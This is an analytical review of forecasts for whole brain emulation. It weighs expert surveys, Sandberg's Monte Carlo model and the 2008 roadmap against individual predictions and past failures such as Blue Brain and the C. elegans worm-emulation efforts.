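Because of the word "revive", the mean of 62% may also mix views about technology with views about personal identity. When the team asked whether an optimal emulation would be genuine revival, 16 of the 22 practitioners at least leaned towards yes, and five at least leaned towards no. Someone who leaned towards no could have given WBE a high probability, because a computer would one day run an accurate copy of the person, or a probability near zero, because a copy is not the person.

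McKenzie and colleagues also asked which revival method would be available first. Fourteen practitioners chose WBE, and another wrote that it would be first at least for people preserved before 2025. Five chose cell repair, two chose nanotechnology and one was unsure. These answers add up to 23, one more than the number of respondents, so the team may have counted someone twice. The answers rank three technologies that do not exist, and even the first to arrive could be centuries away.

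The practitioners did give dates for a different milestone, the reversible cryopreservation of a human patient. This means cooling someone for long-term storage and later returning them to lasting good health, without rebuilding the brain or copying it into a computer. Of the 19 who gave a 50% date, 15 chose a period ending by 2100. But 14 of 20 could not be 90% confident until after 2100, if ever. Reversible cryopreservation could come before or after WBE. Most of the practitioners ranked WBE first, but only among ways of reviving people preserved with today's methods, and reversible cryopreservation would depend on much better methods.

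McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge selection bias. They recruited through the speakers at a biostasis conference and the professional networks of people who had written an earlier roadmap for the field. Practitioners presumably entered biostasis because they thought it had a chance of working, and some have money or a career at stake. The team also acknowledges that respondents might have given answers that colleagues would like, but adds that people interested in biostasis "are not known for being especially agreeable". Seven of the fourteen people who wrote the paper declare ties to organisations that preserve people or brains or develop preservation methods. Two of those seven, McKenzie and Kendziorra, also ran the 2024 survey of neuroscientists.

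Both surveys included nearly the same question about whether long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons, which allows a rough comparison. Of the 21 practitioners, 17 (81%) agreed, compared with 70.5% of the neuroscientists, a difference of only about two people in a group that small. So the practitioners' view of how brains store memories is fairly ordinary. If they are too optimistic, it is more likely to be about what future engineers will manage to do with a preserved brain, and no survey has compared their views on that with a neutral group's using the same wording.

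Specialists disagree about how much detail a brain scan must capture. McKenzie and colleagues expect the answer to affect how quickly WBE arrives, but probably not whether it does. Laboratory methods can already locate some molecules in tissue, and the team sees these methods as forerunners of ones that could map all the important molecules. This is plausible for scanning, but it doesn't resolve some neuroscientists' doubts that anyone could infer function from structure.

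### Earlier polls

The oldest poll on WBE was also about the level of detail. At the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom informally asked participants how detailed an emulation would have to be, but not when one would arrive. Most answers fell between level 4 (networks of spiking neurons) and level 6 (concentrations of chemicals inside cells) on their scale. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought an emulation might, at least at first, need elements of levels 8 or 9, which describe protein complexes. The participants had come to a workshop on how to build an emulation, so they were unlikely to think the task hopeless.

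Sandberg and Bostrom polled another Oxford audience in 2011, at a conference on machine intelligence. Their report, *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), gives 2050 as the median year by which respondents thought human-level machine intelligence of any kind had a 50% chance of arriving. They asked separately how closely the first such machine would resemble a human brain. As with Caviola and Saad's survey, a reader can't combine the two answers into a forecast for WBE.

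Müller and Bostrom came closer to asking about WBE by name in a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013 and published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked respondents which approaches from a list that included WBE might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one choice. Among respondents who had attended two conferences on general AI in Oxford, 46% chose WBE, while none of those drawn from the hundred most-cited AI researchers did.

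Only 29 of those hundred researchers replied, but the difference between 46% and 0% is too large to be due to chance. The conference-goers had come to discuss general AI and its consequences, and many probably knew the arguments for emulation. The highly cited researchers had built their careers on other methods and may never have thought much about emulation. Pooling the two groups would give a figure that described neither and depended mostly on how many people from each had replied.

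Grace and colleagues have surveyed AI researchers on a much larger scale since 2016, in a series first reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). Their main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Any machine that met this standard would count, including an emulation, and the published results give no separate date for WBE. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI systems might have subjective experience. Caviola and Saad report that the median year for a 50% chance was 2050, the same as in their own survey, but neither result is a date for emulation.

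In May 2023, thirty researchers from neuroscience, neurotechnology, AI and AI safety met near Oxford for two days to discuss whether anyone could speed up WBE. They would have been a good group to ask when WBE will arrive, though not a neutral one. But Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records a vote on the most promising project. The first prize of $3,000 went to a plan to compare available methods of imaging neurons, synapses and membrane proteins, so that researchers could choose which to develop for emulation.

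## What dates come from models of the required technology?

A forecaster can get a date without polling anyone by listing the technologies that WBE needs and estimating when the last of them will be ready. Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, did this in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) and got a median of 2064. A Monte Carlo model simulates a process thousands of times with different random inputs and counts the outcomes. Most of the inputs here are, as Sandberg says, his own guesses, so the median mainly reflects those guesses.

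### One run of the model

Sandberg assumes that WBE needs enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a scanner that can capture a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Each run goes through these steps:

1. Draw a level of detail at random, and convert it into a computing requirement, C. The draws centre on the more detailed side of level 5 (electrophysiology), roughly where opinion at the 2007 workshop lay, and typically vary by about one level.
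2. Draw a budget, B, between $1 million and $1 billion. The draw is even on a logarithmic scale, so $1–10 million is as likely as $100 million–$1 billion.
3. Draw a future for computing, M(t), which is the computing power that a dollar buys in year t. To get one, the program picks points at random from Koh and Magee's historical data and fits an S-shaped curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off.
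4. Find the first year in which M(t) × B reaches C. This is the hardware date. If the curve levels off too low, there isn't one.
5. Draw the year in which research on brain-scale scanning starts in earnest, from the 30 years after 2014. Add a scanning time, with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, to get the scanning date. Add a separate and much more variable time to the same starting year, with a standard deviation of 30, to get the neuroscience date.
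6. Take the latest of the three dates.

Suppose a run draws level 5, for which the 2008 roadmap gives a requirement of 10²² calculations per second, and a budget of $100 million. The hardware is ready once a dollar buys 10¹⁴ calculations per second, say in 2058. If scanning research starts in 2030 and takes 12 years, and the neuroscience takes 25, those dates are 2042 and 2055. The run's answer is 2058, and hardware was the last to arrive. (The dates in this example are invented.)

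The three dates rest on different kinds of evidence. The hardware date at least starts from historical data. Sandberg bases the scanning date on an analogy with the Human Genome Project, which took about a decade. He calls neuroscience the hardest part to estimate, because nobody will know which past projects it resembles until the work is well under way.

Even with historical data, the future price of computing is very uncertain. By 2100, the middle 90% of Sandberg's computing curves run from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁴⁶ MIPS (million instructions per second) per dollar. The top figure is physically absurd, because one dollar would buy more computing than a hundred kilograms of matter could do under the limit Sandberg cites, about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram.

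### What 100,000 runs gave

Among the runs in which WBE arrived, it arrived before 2040 in only 2.4%, before 2053 in 25%, before 2064 in 50% and before 2080 in 75%. Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56% of these runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Which technology comes last affects what arrival would look like. If hardware comes last, researchers will probably have emulated smaller animals first, so there will be plenty of warning. The first human emulation will also be expensive, because the model is set up so that it costs between $1 million and $1 billion in these runs. If neuroscience comes last, the field may seem stuck for decades while computers get cheaper, and then a breakthrough could make emulations possible and cheap almost at once. In the most extreme tenth of cases, $1 million would pay for 10¹⁶ emulations on arrival, though Sandberg isn't sure how seriously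 to take such cases.

Sandberg leaves out the price of energy. Most of his runs need far more power per emulation than a biological brain uses, and some need more than the world's current electricity production. Some of the hardware-limited dates are therefore probably too early.

### The chance that WBE arrives at all

The median of 2064 covers only the runs in which WBE arrives. In the other 20% of runs, computing power levels off before the project can afford what it needs, and WBE never arrives. Across all runs, the chance of WBE by 2064 is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%.

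Only 80% of runs ever succeed, so half of all runs equals 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8) of the successful ones. Of the successful runs, 50% have succeeded by 2064 and 75% by 2080, so linear interpolation puts the median over all runs at about 2072. There is no year by which 90% of all runs have succeeded.

The corrected median is very close to the Metaculus crowd's November 2073. But the crowd gives a 25% chance of arrival before 2042, while Sandberg's model has almost no arrivals before 2040.

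Sandberg warns that the 20% "should not be taken as a serious bound on probability of WBE". The figure follows from current guesses about the brain and current trends in computing, and it could be wrong in either direction. The ceiling on computing power may be too low, since a rich enough civilisation might keep buying more. Removing the ceiling would probably turn many failed runs into late successes, so the 40% for 2064 would not change much.

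The 20% could also be too low, because it counts only failures of hardware. Sandberg assumes that researchers will eventually work out how to turn a scan into a model, and says that nobody can estimate the probability of this. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 did answer a similar question, giving a median estimate of 62% that a map and recordings of one animal's brain would be enough to emulate it. Applying that figure to Sandberg's model reduces the chance of WBE ever arriving to 0.8 × 0.62, or just under 50%, so the model no longer has a median year. The chance by 2064 falls to about 25%. This calculation crudely combines two different questions, but it shows that the median depends heavily on assuming that the neuroscience will succeed.

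### The same guesses with other computing data

An appendix to Sandberg's paper gives the results from earlier versions, which used the economist William Nordhaus's data on computing power. A second appendix keeps the newer data but replaces the S-curve with an exponential curve, which never levels off. Sandberg's guesses about scanning and neuroscience stay the same throughout.

| | Main version | Nordhaus's data | Exponential curve |
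|---|---|---|---|
| Median, if WBE arrives | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Runs that never arrive | 20% | 51% | none, in principle |
| Chance by 2064, all runs | 40% | about 29% | very low |
| Median, all runs | about 2072 | none | 2115 |

Comparing only the published medians of the first two versions is misleading. The version with Nordhaus's data has the earlier median, 2059, but it gives WBE a lower probability of arriving by any date after about 2050. The median excludes runs that never produce an emulation, which are more than half of the total, and there would be no median year if they were included. It is early partly because so many runs with slow hardware are excluded.

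The exponential version also gives late dates, but because a single exponential follows the long-run trend and misses the faster growth after 2000. Computers therefore take much longer to become powerful enough. They always reach the required power eventually, so no run should fail.

The choice of curve alone moves the median date by 51 years, almost as much as the gap between 2064 and the neuroscientists' 2125. Sandberg's statement that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically" is therefore not true of the date, though it is fair for his broader conclusion that WBE could go from very unlikely to quite likely within a few decades.

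### A misquoted date, and what the 2008 roadmap says

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), credits the 2008 roadmap with an estimate of "approximately 50 percent probability of WBE by 2064". The figure comes from the 2014 model and assumes that WBE arrives at some point, a condition the review omits. Without that condition, the model gave a probability of 40%. A reader of the review could easily conclude that a workshop of specialists had agreed on even odds, when the estimate came from one researcher's model.

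Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND review, and the team reports that the drafts sometimes cited the wrong version of a paper. Each co-author then checked every reference. This may be one of the errors they missed, though a person could also have confused two papers on the same subject that share an author and an institute.

In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of things to simulate at each level of detail by the calculations each would need, then estimated when $1 million would buy that much computing power. They assumed that ordinary computers would keep improving tenfold every 6.4 years and supercomputers tenfold every 3.7 years.

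| Level of detail | Calculations per second | Earliest year, ordinary computers | Earliest year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Chemicals inside cells | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7. Proteins | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

A project with $1 billion could start about 19 years earlier on the slower trend, or 11 years earlier on the faster one. The table has no probabilities and no dates for scanning or neuroscience. Each year in it is the earliest at which computers could run an emulation in real time, if everything else were ready.

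Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation "should be possible before mid-century" if electrophysiological models (level 5) are enough. Their figures easily support this on the faster trend. On the slower trend, level 5 becomes possible in 2068 for $1 million and in 2049 for $1 billion, so the conclusion holds only for a very well-funded project.

The faster trend has already proved wrong for level 4. It implied that by 2019, $1 million would buy enough computing power to run a human-sized network of spiking neurons in real time. In 2024 the Fudan team ran its simulation on 14,000 GPUs at only 1/120 of natural speed, and $1 million would have covered just $71 per GPU. The slower trend's date for the same level, 2042, could still be right.

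### Is hardware really the obstacle?

Hardware holds back WBE in Sandberg's model more often than the 56% suggests, because that figure leaves out the runs in which WBE never arrived for lack of hardware. With those runs included, hardware came last or never arrived in about 65% of all runs. In the version with Nordhaus's data, the share is about 67%, even though neuroscience came last in 51% of successful runs and hardware in only 32%.

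In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues called the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than hardware. Researchers rarely have a wiring map and activity recordings from the same animal. Even when they do, the recordings often aren't enough to determine the model's parameters, so they also need to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes. In the best-mapped cubic millimetre of human brain, people have fully corrected the tracings of only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

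Recent simulations fit this account. In their commentary *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone say that the most powerful computers are close to being able to simulate the human brain at scale, and ask whether its size or its complexity will be the harder problem. In 2025, a Japanese and American team used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. Making such simulations biologically realistic would take "much more experimental data production and model building work", according to a comment quoted in GeekWire. This support isn't wholly independent, because Anton Arkhipov worked on both the Fugaku simulation and the 2025 report.

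None of this directly contradicts the model, because Zanichelli and colleagues describe what holds researchers back now, while the model estimates which technology will arrive last. Data could be the main problem until 2050, and hardware could still arrive last if an emulation turns out to need level 6.

Their computing estimates are a stronger challenge. They estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 million calculations per second if the model treats it as a single point, and 4 million if it divides it into five compartments. At the higher rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The roadmap's figure for level 5 is nearly 30,000 times higher, mainly because it divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments. Human neurons may well take more computation to simulate than mouse neurons, but probably not thousands of times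 more. If five compartments are enough, hardware would be a much smaller obstacle than the roadmap's level 5 figure implies.

A well-funded project might already be able to afford the hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum memo written partly with AI, estimates that running one human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. That is about $175 million to $700 million a year, which is within Sandberg's range of budgets.

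The 2014 model may also contain a units error. Sandberg writes that WBE is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS, which he describes as roughly the level of proteins. The roadmap's figure for that level is 10²⁶ calculations per second, or only about 10²⁰ MIPS. Any error may be only in the write-up, but if the program also treated the roadmap's figures as MIPS, it overestimated the required computing power by a factor of a million. That would make the hardware dates 22 to 38 years too late at the roadmap's growth rates.

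Sandberg may have been too optimistic about memory, however. He considered only processing speed, because he expected computers to have enough storage many years before they were fast enough. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware limits for mammal-sized brains are instead memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. By their estimate, one top-end GPU is already fast enough for a simple model of a mouse brain, but the model would need the memory of four to seven such GPUs.

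The scanning assumptions also look optimistic now. Sandberg gave large-scale scanning research an equal chance of starting in any year from 2014 to 2044, so it starts by the end of 2026 in about 40% of runs. He meant a shift to industrial work aimed at a whole brain, which has not happened for humans. The largest current efforts are aiming for 10 mm³ of mouse brain, which is 2–3% of the total. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, a review of scanning methods, describes a full mouse map as within reach but a human one as "a more distant goal". Removing the runs in which the research starts by the end of 2026 moves the average starting year from 2029 to 2035. The median arrival date would move by less than those six years, because hardware was the bottleneck in most runs.

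### Technologies the models leave out

Any required technology missing from a model like Sandberg's can only make the true date later, unless researchers find a way around it. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues that most WBE forecasts have this problem because they usually consider only a fraction of the network of technologies that WBE depends on. One slow technology among those left out could hold up everything else, and it may not be obvious in advance which one it will be.

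A forecaster who overlooks some of the technologies that WBE requires will be too optimistic. Suppose that each technology independently has an 80% chance of being ready by 2064. If WBE needs three, the chance that all of them are ready is 0.8³, or 51%. If it needs ten, the chance is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The true drop would be smaller because real technologies aren't independent. Better microscopes help neuroscience, and faster computers help with almost everything.

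Sandberg's model draws a single date for neuroscience, which is meant to cover image analysis, experiments and the testing of finished models. He made that date very uncertain because it covers so much. This is still different from drawing a date for each part and taking the latest. The model also has no separate date for recording the activity of living brains.

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom were less worried about bottlenecks than Alstott. They thought the technologies were so interlinked that work could advance on all of them at once, without any one having to come first. But they said slow progress in one area could hold back the others by reducing demand and funding. They also thought the technologies specific to WBE, such as working out a neuron's properties from an image, would be the hardest to forecast, because few people worked on them and there was little commercial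 reason to do so. This is quite close to Alstott's worry. A model that extrapolates computer prices uses the best data available, but that data covers the technology least likely to be neglected.

Eth, Foust and Whale published *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* in April 2014, alongside Alstott's article, and asked whether WBE was plausible by 2063. They identified four necessary technologies: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and environment. They thought the greatest uncertainties were whether anyone would develop tiny probes that could collect data from neurons in a living brain, and whether the culture around WBE would be cooperative or competitive. They used these uncertainties to build four scenarios, and judged the most likely to be one in which WBE arrives and people use it for moderately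 cooperative ends.

The most likely of four scenarios can have a probability of only slightly more than 25%, so this judgement doesn't imply that WBE will probably arrive by 2063. If WBE also arrives in one of the less likely scenarios, its total probability is higher than that of the most likely scenario alone. The judgement is therefore compatible with Sandberg's 40%, and with a wide range of other figures. The probes matter less if researchers can learn what they need from preserved brains, as Sandberg assumes. If they can't, 2063 looks early, because there is no foreseeable way to record every neuron in a human brain.

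A more recent paper, *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (Igarashi, 2025), addresses part of Alstott's objection by extrapolating progress in measurement (cell-type classification, connection mapping and large-scale recordings of activity) as well as in supercomputers. Igarashi, who also worked on the Fugaku simulation, estimates that a cell-by-cell simulation of a whole mouse brain could be feasible around 2034, one of a marmoset (a small monkey) around 2044, and one of a human probably later than that. These dates are for simulations, not emulations. The human estimate has no upper limit, so it is consistent with Schons's cost-based estimate of the late 2040s, Sandberg's 2064 and the neuroscientists' 2125.

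## What have individual specialists predicted, and how have past predictions fared?

The most detailed recent forecast from one person comes from Schons. His 2026 essay gives a date and a budget for three sizes of brain:

| Brain | Date | Cost | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a million neurons (fish larva or insect) | 2029–2034 | about $100 million | none given |
| Mouse | 2030s | about $1 billion | ten more years, ten times the cost |
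| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 more years, ten times the cost |

The mouse and human figures apply only if the small brain is emulated first, which requires a funder as well as better data. All of Schons's figures are for generic emulations.

He calls the figures optimistic, and his error bars extend only towards later dates and higher costs. The late 2040s is therefore the earliest date in his range, though it's the one people are most likely to quote. He gives no probabilities, so we can't work out a median year from the range. Even his latest date, the late 2090s, is earlier than the surveyed neuroscientists' median of 2125, but they were asked about a harder event, an emulation that matches one particular person.

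Schons says his estimate for the small brain comes from dozens of conversations with experts and "guesses informed by technological trendlines". As recently as 2023 he thought the idea was absurd. That year a report from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the traced neurons would cost another $7–21 billion.

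Three advances changed his mind. Technicians can now swell brain tissue to 20 times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can image it. The non-profit E11 Bio has developed protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour. Google's PATHFINDER software cuts human correction about 80-fold, which would reduce Wellcome's cost figure for that work to roughly $90–260 million. Schons now thinks a mouse map could take about five years. He puts the cost at $100 million in one place and in the low hundreds of millions in another.

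His budget for a human emulation is harder to reconcile with the rest of the essay. He estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost $100 billion at current equipment prices, yet he allows only tens of billions for the first human emulation, which needs a connectome and much else. He must be assuming that prices will fall sharply. For a human connectome to cost $10 billion, the whole process would have to cost about 12 cents a neuron, and correction alone now costs about $1,000 for a single rodent neuron. His tenfold error bar on cost is wide enough to cover the gap, but a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars would have far fewer possible funders.

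### The toolmakers

A May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle that maps brains, gave very similar dates: three to eight years for the zebrafish and the fly, and a few decades for humans. The article is about the report that Schons led, and it quotes him and Anton Arkhipov, the institute's co-author on that report, so it isn't an independent forecast. It was written by a communications specialist, and its claim that scientists now see human emulation as "a matter of when, not if" is too strong, because about one in ten of the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave human WBE less than a 10% chance of ever being achievable.

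Other toolmakers avoid dates. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) argue for starting with the worm, by recording and stimulating every neuron and then mapping the same animal's wiring and molecules. They hope the methods will scale up to larger brains, "perhaps someday even the human brain". Boyden is a professor of neurotechnology at MIT, and someone in his position would probably be the most likely to have a private reason to think human emulation was close.

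Kenneth Hayworth, who designs machines that slice and image brain tissue, has worked openly towards uploading for longer than almost any other scientist. He has never promised a result soon. In an interview with MIRI, *Ken Hayworth on brain emulation prospects* (2014), he called human emulation "almost unimaginably difficult" and said it was "ludicrous to expect significant progress" in the next decade or two. In *An argument for the scientific and technical plausibility of mind uploading* (2015), he answered a writer who had dismissed uploading as "science fantasy". He defended it as technically achievable but said he was not arguing that it would happen "within the next few decades".

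His later statements are no more precise. Hayworth (2018), in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, imagined preserved patients waking "decades or centuries later". At a workshop recorded in *Episode 2* from Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes WBE research, he put human uploading "at least many, many decades away". Hayworth is also president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, and a distant date helps that cause because preservation is most attractive if uploading will come eventually but too late for people alive now.

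In 2014, Hayworth named one project that he thought a funder could complete in ten years. It would preserve, stain and divide a whole mouse brain, then image large regions with a "farm" of hundreds of simplified electron microscopes. Twelve years later, the largest synapse-level map of a mouse brain covers about 0.2% of it. His forecast depended on funding, so it was not exactly wrong. Schons's dates also depend on funding, so they could slip in the same way even if the science goes as expected.

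Randal Koene of Carboncopies came closer to naming a year in a 2017 talk. According to Mindful's *Would You Upload Your Brain to the Cloud?*, he said that wiring diagrams would capture the features of brain circuits that give rise to the mind, possibly by 2075 to 2100. As the magazine words it, that range is for the wiring diagrams, so a working emulation might come later. Koene spoke at the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop about how to make emulation arrive sooner, but the workshop report records no new date.

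Any agreement among these people comes partly from talking to one another. In his essay, Schons thanks Boyden, Körding, Hayworth and Arkhipov, along with Sandberg, whose model gave the year 2064.

### The earliest and latest dates

The earliest dates come from company founders. At the same 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome discussed the possibility of uploading a human brain by May 2028. He thought a scan of every synapse would take a year and cost under $100 million, less than a thousandth of Schons's figure for the first human connectome. The Foresight Institute only summarises the talk, so McIntyre may have been describing what an all-out effort could achieve rather than what he expected.

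Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, said in March 2026 that "mind migration" to the cloud was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. The source is TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026), an interview summary that misspells the company's name, so the wording may not be exactly his. Eon was raising money at the time, according to the same summary.

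The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a society of emulated workers, said at the 2023 workshop that the age of emulations could begin "in the next century". The phrase could mean either within the next hundred years or during the 2100s.

Academic neuroscientists outside the emulation field tend to expect a longer wait. In a 2025 essay quoted in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist*, Dobromir Rahnev thought predictions of 2045 and of the end of this century were both too early. He would be "shocked" if uploading worked within 100 years, though he thought it might happen in 200.

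Six researchers at MIT gave their views in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, and none gave a date for doing this in humans. Alan Jasanoff found it "hard to imagine how this could be done", but added "never say never". Ila Fiete thought it could be possible. The question was about transferring consciousness, and Jasanoff's doubt was partly about why brains have experiences at all. Someone could share that doubt and still expect an emulation that behaves like a person.

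Even Google, whose software did much to change Schons's mind, is cautious about modelling the human brain. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes modelling its 86 billion neurons as still "out of reach". Schons would agree with that as a statement about the present.

### Markram's ten years

The most famous prediction whose date has passed came from Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brains in biological detail. In 2009 he told a TED audience that, if Blue Brain succeeded, he would send a hologram of a whole brain emulation to appear before them in ten years (Mineault, 2026, *The Future of the Brain, past and present*).

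Markram's prediction was conditional, so a lenient judge could say it wasn't wrong. But funders treated a very similar idea as a plan. In 2013 the European Union awarded about €1 billion to the Human Brain Project, which grew out of Blue Brain and aimed, among other things, to build large simulations of rodent and human brains. A year later, according to an essay in Scientific American, more than 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to the project's vision of how to simulate a brain and to Markram's leadership. He lost the leadership in 2015, and the project turned partly to building shared data and software for neuroscience.

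No emulation appeared in 2019. Blue Brain ended in 2024, according to the notes for *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud*, an episode of the podcast Prosthetic Gods. The project left behind detailed models of brain tissue, but the detail may not have added much. Mineault cites journal reviewers who judged the results of one recent paper from the collaboration solid, but thought a much smaller part of the model would probably have produced them.

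In an afterword to the 2014 book *The Future of the Brain*, Christof Koch and Gary Marcus predicted a backlash against brain simulation. Writing as a visitor from 2064, they recall that the early simulations proved "computationally underpowered and inaccurate" and that the field lost public support in the 2020s as a result. The backlash had already begun by the time the book appeared in November 2014, so the prediction took less foresight than it might seem.

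The obvious lesson for sceptics is to distrust anyone who promises a human brain in ten years, but Mineault draws a narrower one. He thinks Markram overpromised, but also that the project was too purely computational. It set out to simulate details inside cells that nobody had the tools to measure, and its members never intended to measure them. Over the same period, the Allen Institute promised atlases of cell types and connections, with a budget and a plan for each, and delivered them.

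On that reading, forecasts of data collection deserve more trust than forecasts of working brain emulations. Schons makes both. He extrapolates his prices for mapping a mouse brain from existing maps, but his human date is for a working emulation, and nobody has yet built a validated emulation of a brain of any size.

### Forty years of worms

Markram's project could have failed because human brains are so large. The worm *C. elegans* offers no such excuse. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a nearly complete map of their connections since 1986. Asterisk's essay on the subject, by a researcher who is trying to emulate the worm himself, covers most of the attempts:

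| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Ambitious models planned in Oregon and Japan | Neither got off the ground |
| 2004 | Virtual C. elegans, Hiroshima University | Responded to virtual pokes on the head and did little else |
| 2011 onwards | OpenWorm, an open-source collaboration | Published models, but little progress towards a realistic whole brain in the past decade |
| 2011–2012 | Nemaload, David Dalrymple's project at MIT | Abandoned |

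The Hiroshima team didn't know the electrical properties of the worm's neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that made the virtual worm react correctly to a poke. Later projects also had to fill gaps with guesses. OpenWorm began with a New Year's resolution on Twitter in 2010, and within a few years The Atlantic asked whether its virtual worm was the first sign of the singularity. The project still exists, but it lacks the data to go much further.

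Dalrymple made the clearest forecast, in the comments under a LessWrong post, *Looking At Progress On C. elgans* (2011). He expected to finish simulating the worm in two or three years. When another commenter asked for a prediction precise enough to register on a prediction website, Dalrymple gave a complete functional simulation a 76% chance of existing by June 2014 and a 99.8% chance by the start of 2020. The website later recorded both predictions as wrong.

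Dalrymple split the last 0.2% into 0.04% for a disaster that disrupted science and 0.16% for the worm being so hard that it took more than eight years. He had therefore considered what ended up happening and given it odds of about 1 in 600. He also admitted that his estimate was probably an example of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, and said that knowing this did not make it go away.

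His account of what the problem required has held up much better than his predicted dates. He argued in 2011 that the worm's connectome was like a circuit diagram that showed the wires but not the components, and that researchers would have to stimulate individual neurons thousands of times and record the effects. Boyden and Körding proposed much the same programme 14 years later.

Another commenter in that thread thought that Ray Kurzweil's date of 2025 for brain emulation was "a bit overoptimistic", but didn't expect it to take much longer. Kurzweil is a futurist known for predicting early dates, and Dalrymple called himself a disciple of his. This secondhand remark is poor evidence of what Kurzweil predicted, so it would be unfair to judge him by it. But 2025 has passed, and anyone who predicted that date in 2011 was wrong by a wide margin.

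Jeff Kaufman, who wrote the post, gave a much longer estimate. He had expected to find a successful worm simulation and found none, so he concluded that human WBE was "probably hundreds of years" away. He explained in the comments that work on the worm had taken 25 years so far and might take ten more. If the worm represented a hundredth of the discovery needed for a human, human emulation would take 100 × 35, or 3,500 years. Early successes might attract enough people to speed up the work tenfold, which would reduce the estimate to 350 years.

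The answer depends almost entirely on the guess that the worm is a hundredth of the work. If it is a tenth, the same calculation gives 35 years. A critic in the thread compared emulation to the Human Genome Project, where most of the effort went into developing methods and the sequencing then went quickly. Kaufman replied that methods for worms might not transfer, since worms are thin and transparent and don't learn much. He admitted that this was not strong evidence and that his error bars were very wide. The ten more years he allowed for the worm have since run out.

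### Are worms a fair test?

Schons thinks critics of WBE give too much weight to the worm, because it is unusually hard to record from. A crawling worm's head is about 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second, while its body twists into shapes that no current tracking software can follow. Recordings have covered half its neurons only in worms held still, and less than a third in worms that can move freely. Researchers have had more success recording from larval zebrafish, even though the fish have several hundred times as many neurons.

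This is a good explanation of why a fish might be emulated before a worm, but a less convincing defence of the field's forecasts, because in 2011 worm researchers were optimistic for the opposite reasons. Dalrymple pointed out that worms are transparent, nearly identical to one another and easy to modify genetically. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm wrote in the same thread that imaging active neurons was orders of magnitude easier in worms than in a mammal's retina.

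Boyden and Körding chose the worm because researchers can already image its whole nervous system while controlling single neurons. The Asterisk essay attributes the earlier lack of progress to the tools for seeing what happens inside living neurons, which in 2013 either didn't exist or weren't ready for practical use, but now are. If that is right, the lack of progress before about 2015 is weak evidence about the future, and the next ten years will be a much fairer test.

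People also disagree about what the failure to emulate the worm implies for larger brains. Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Boyden's laboratory, told the McGovern Institute that it shows a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. This matters for Schons's dates because most of the recent progress that impressed him was in wiring diagrams. One commenter in the 2011 thread was more hopeful, suggesting that if the hard part is understanding individual cells, then it is nearly as hard for 302 neurons as for billions, and a working worm emulation would arrive only shortly before emulations of much larger brains. In that case, forty years of failure wouldn't rule out rapid progress once someone succeeds.

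### The fly that Eon "uploaded"

In March 2026, three years before the start of Schons's range, Eon Systems announced that it had already emulated a small brain. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, described how the company had connected the simple fly brain model from 2024 to a simulated body, and called the result "a real uploaded animal".

Andregg listed serious limitations in the same announcement. Nobody had scanned the original fly's body, so his team could not trace the motor neurons and had to choose how the brain's signals would drive the virtual limbs. The connections could not change, so the virtual fly could not form long-term memories. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called it "still very much a work-in-progress".

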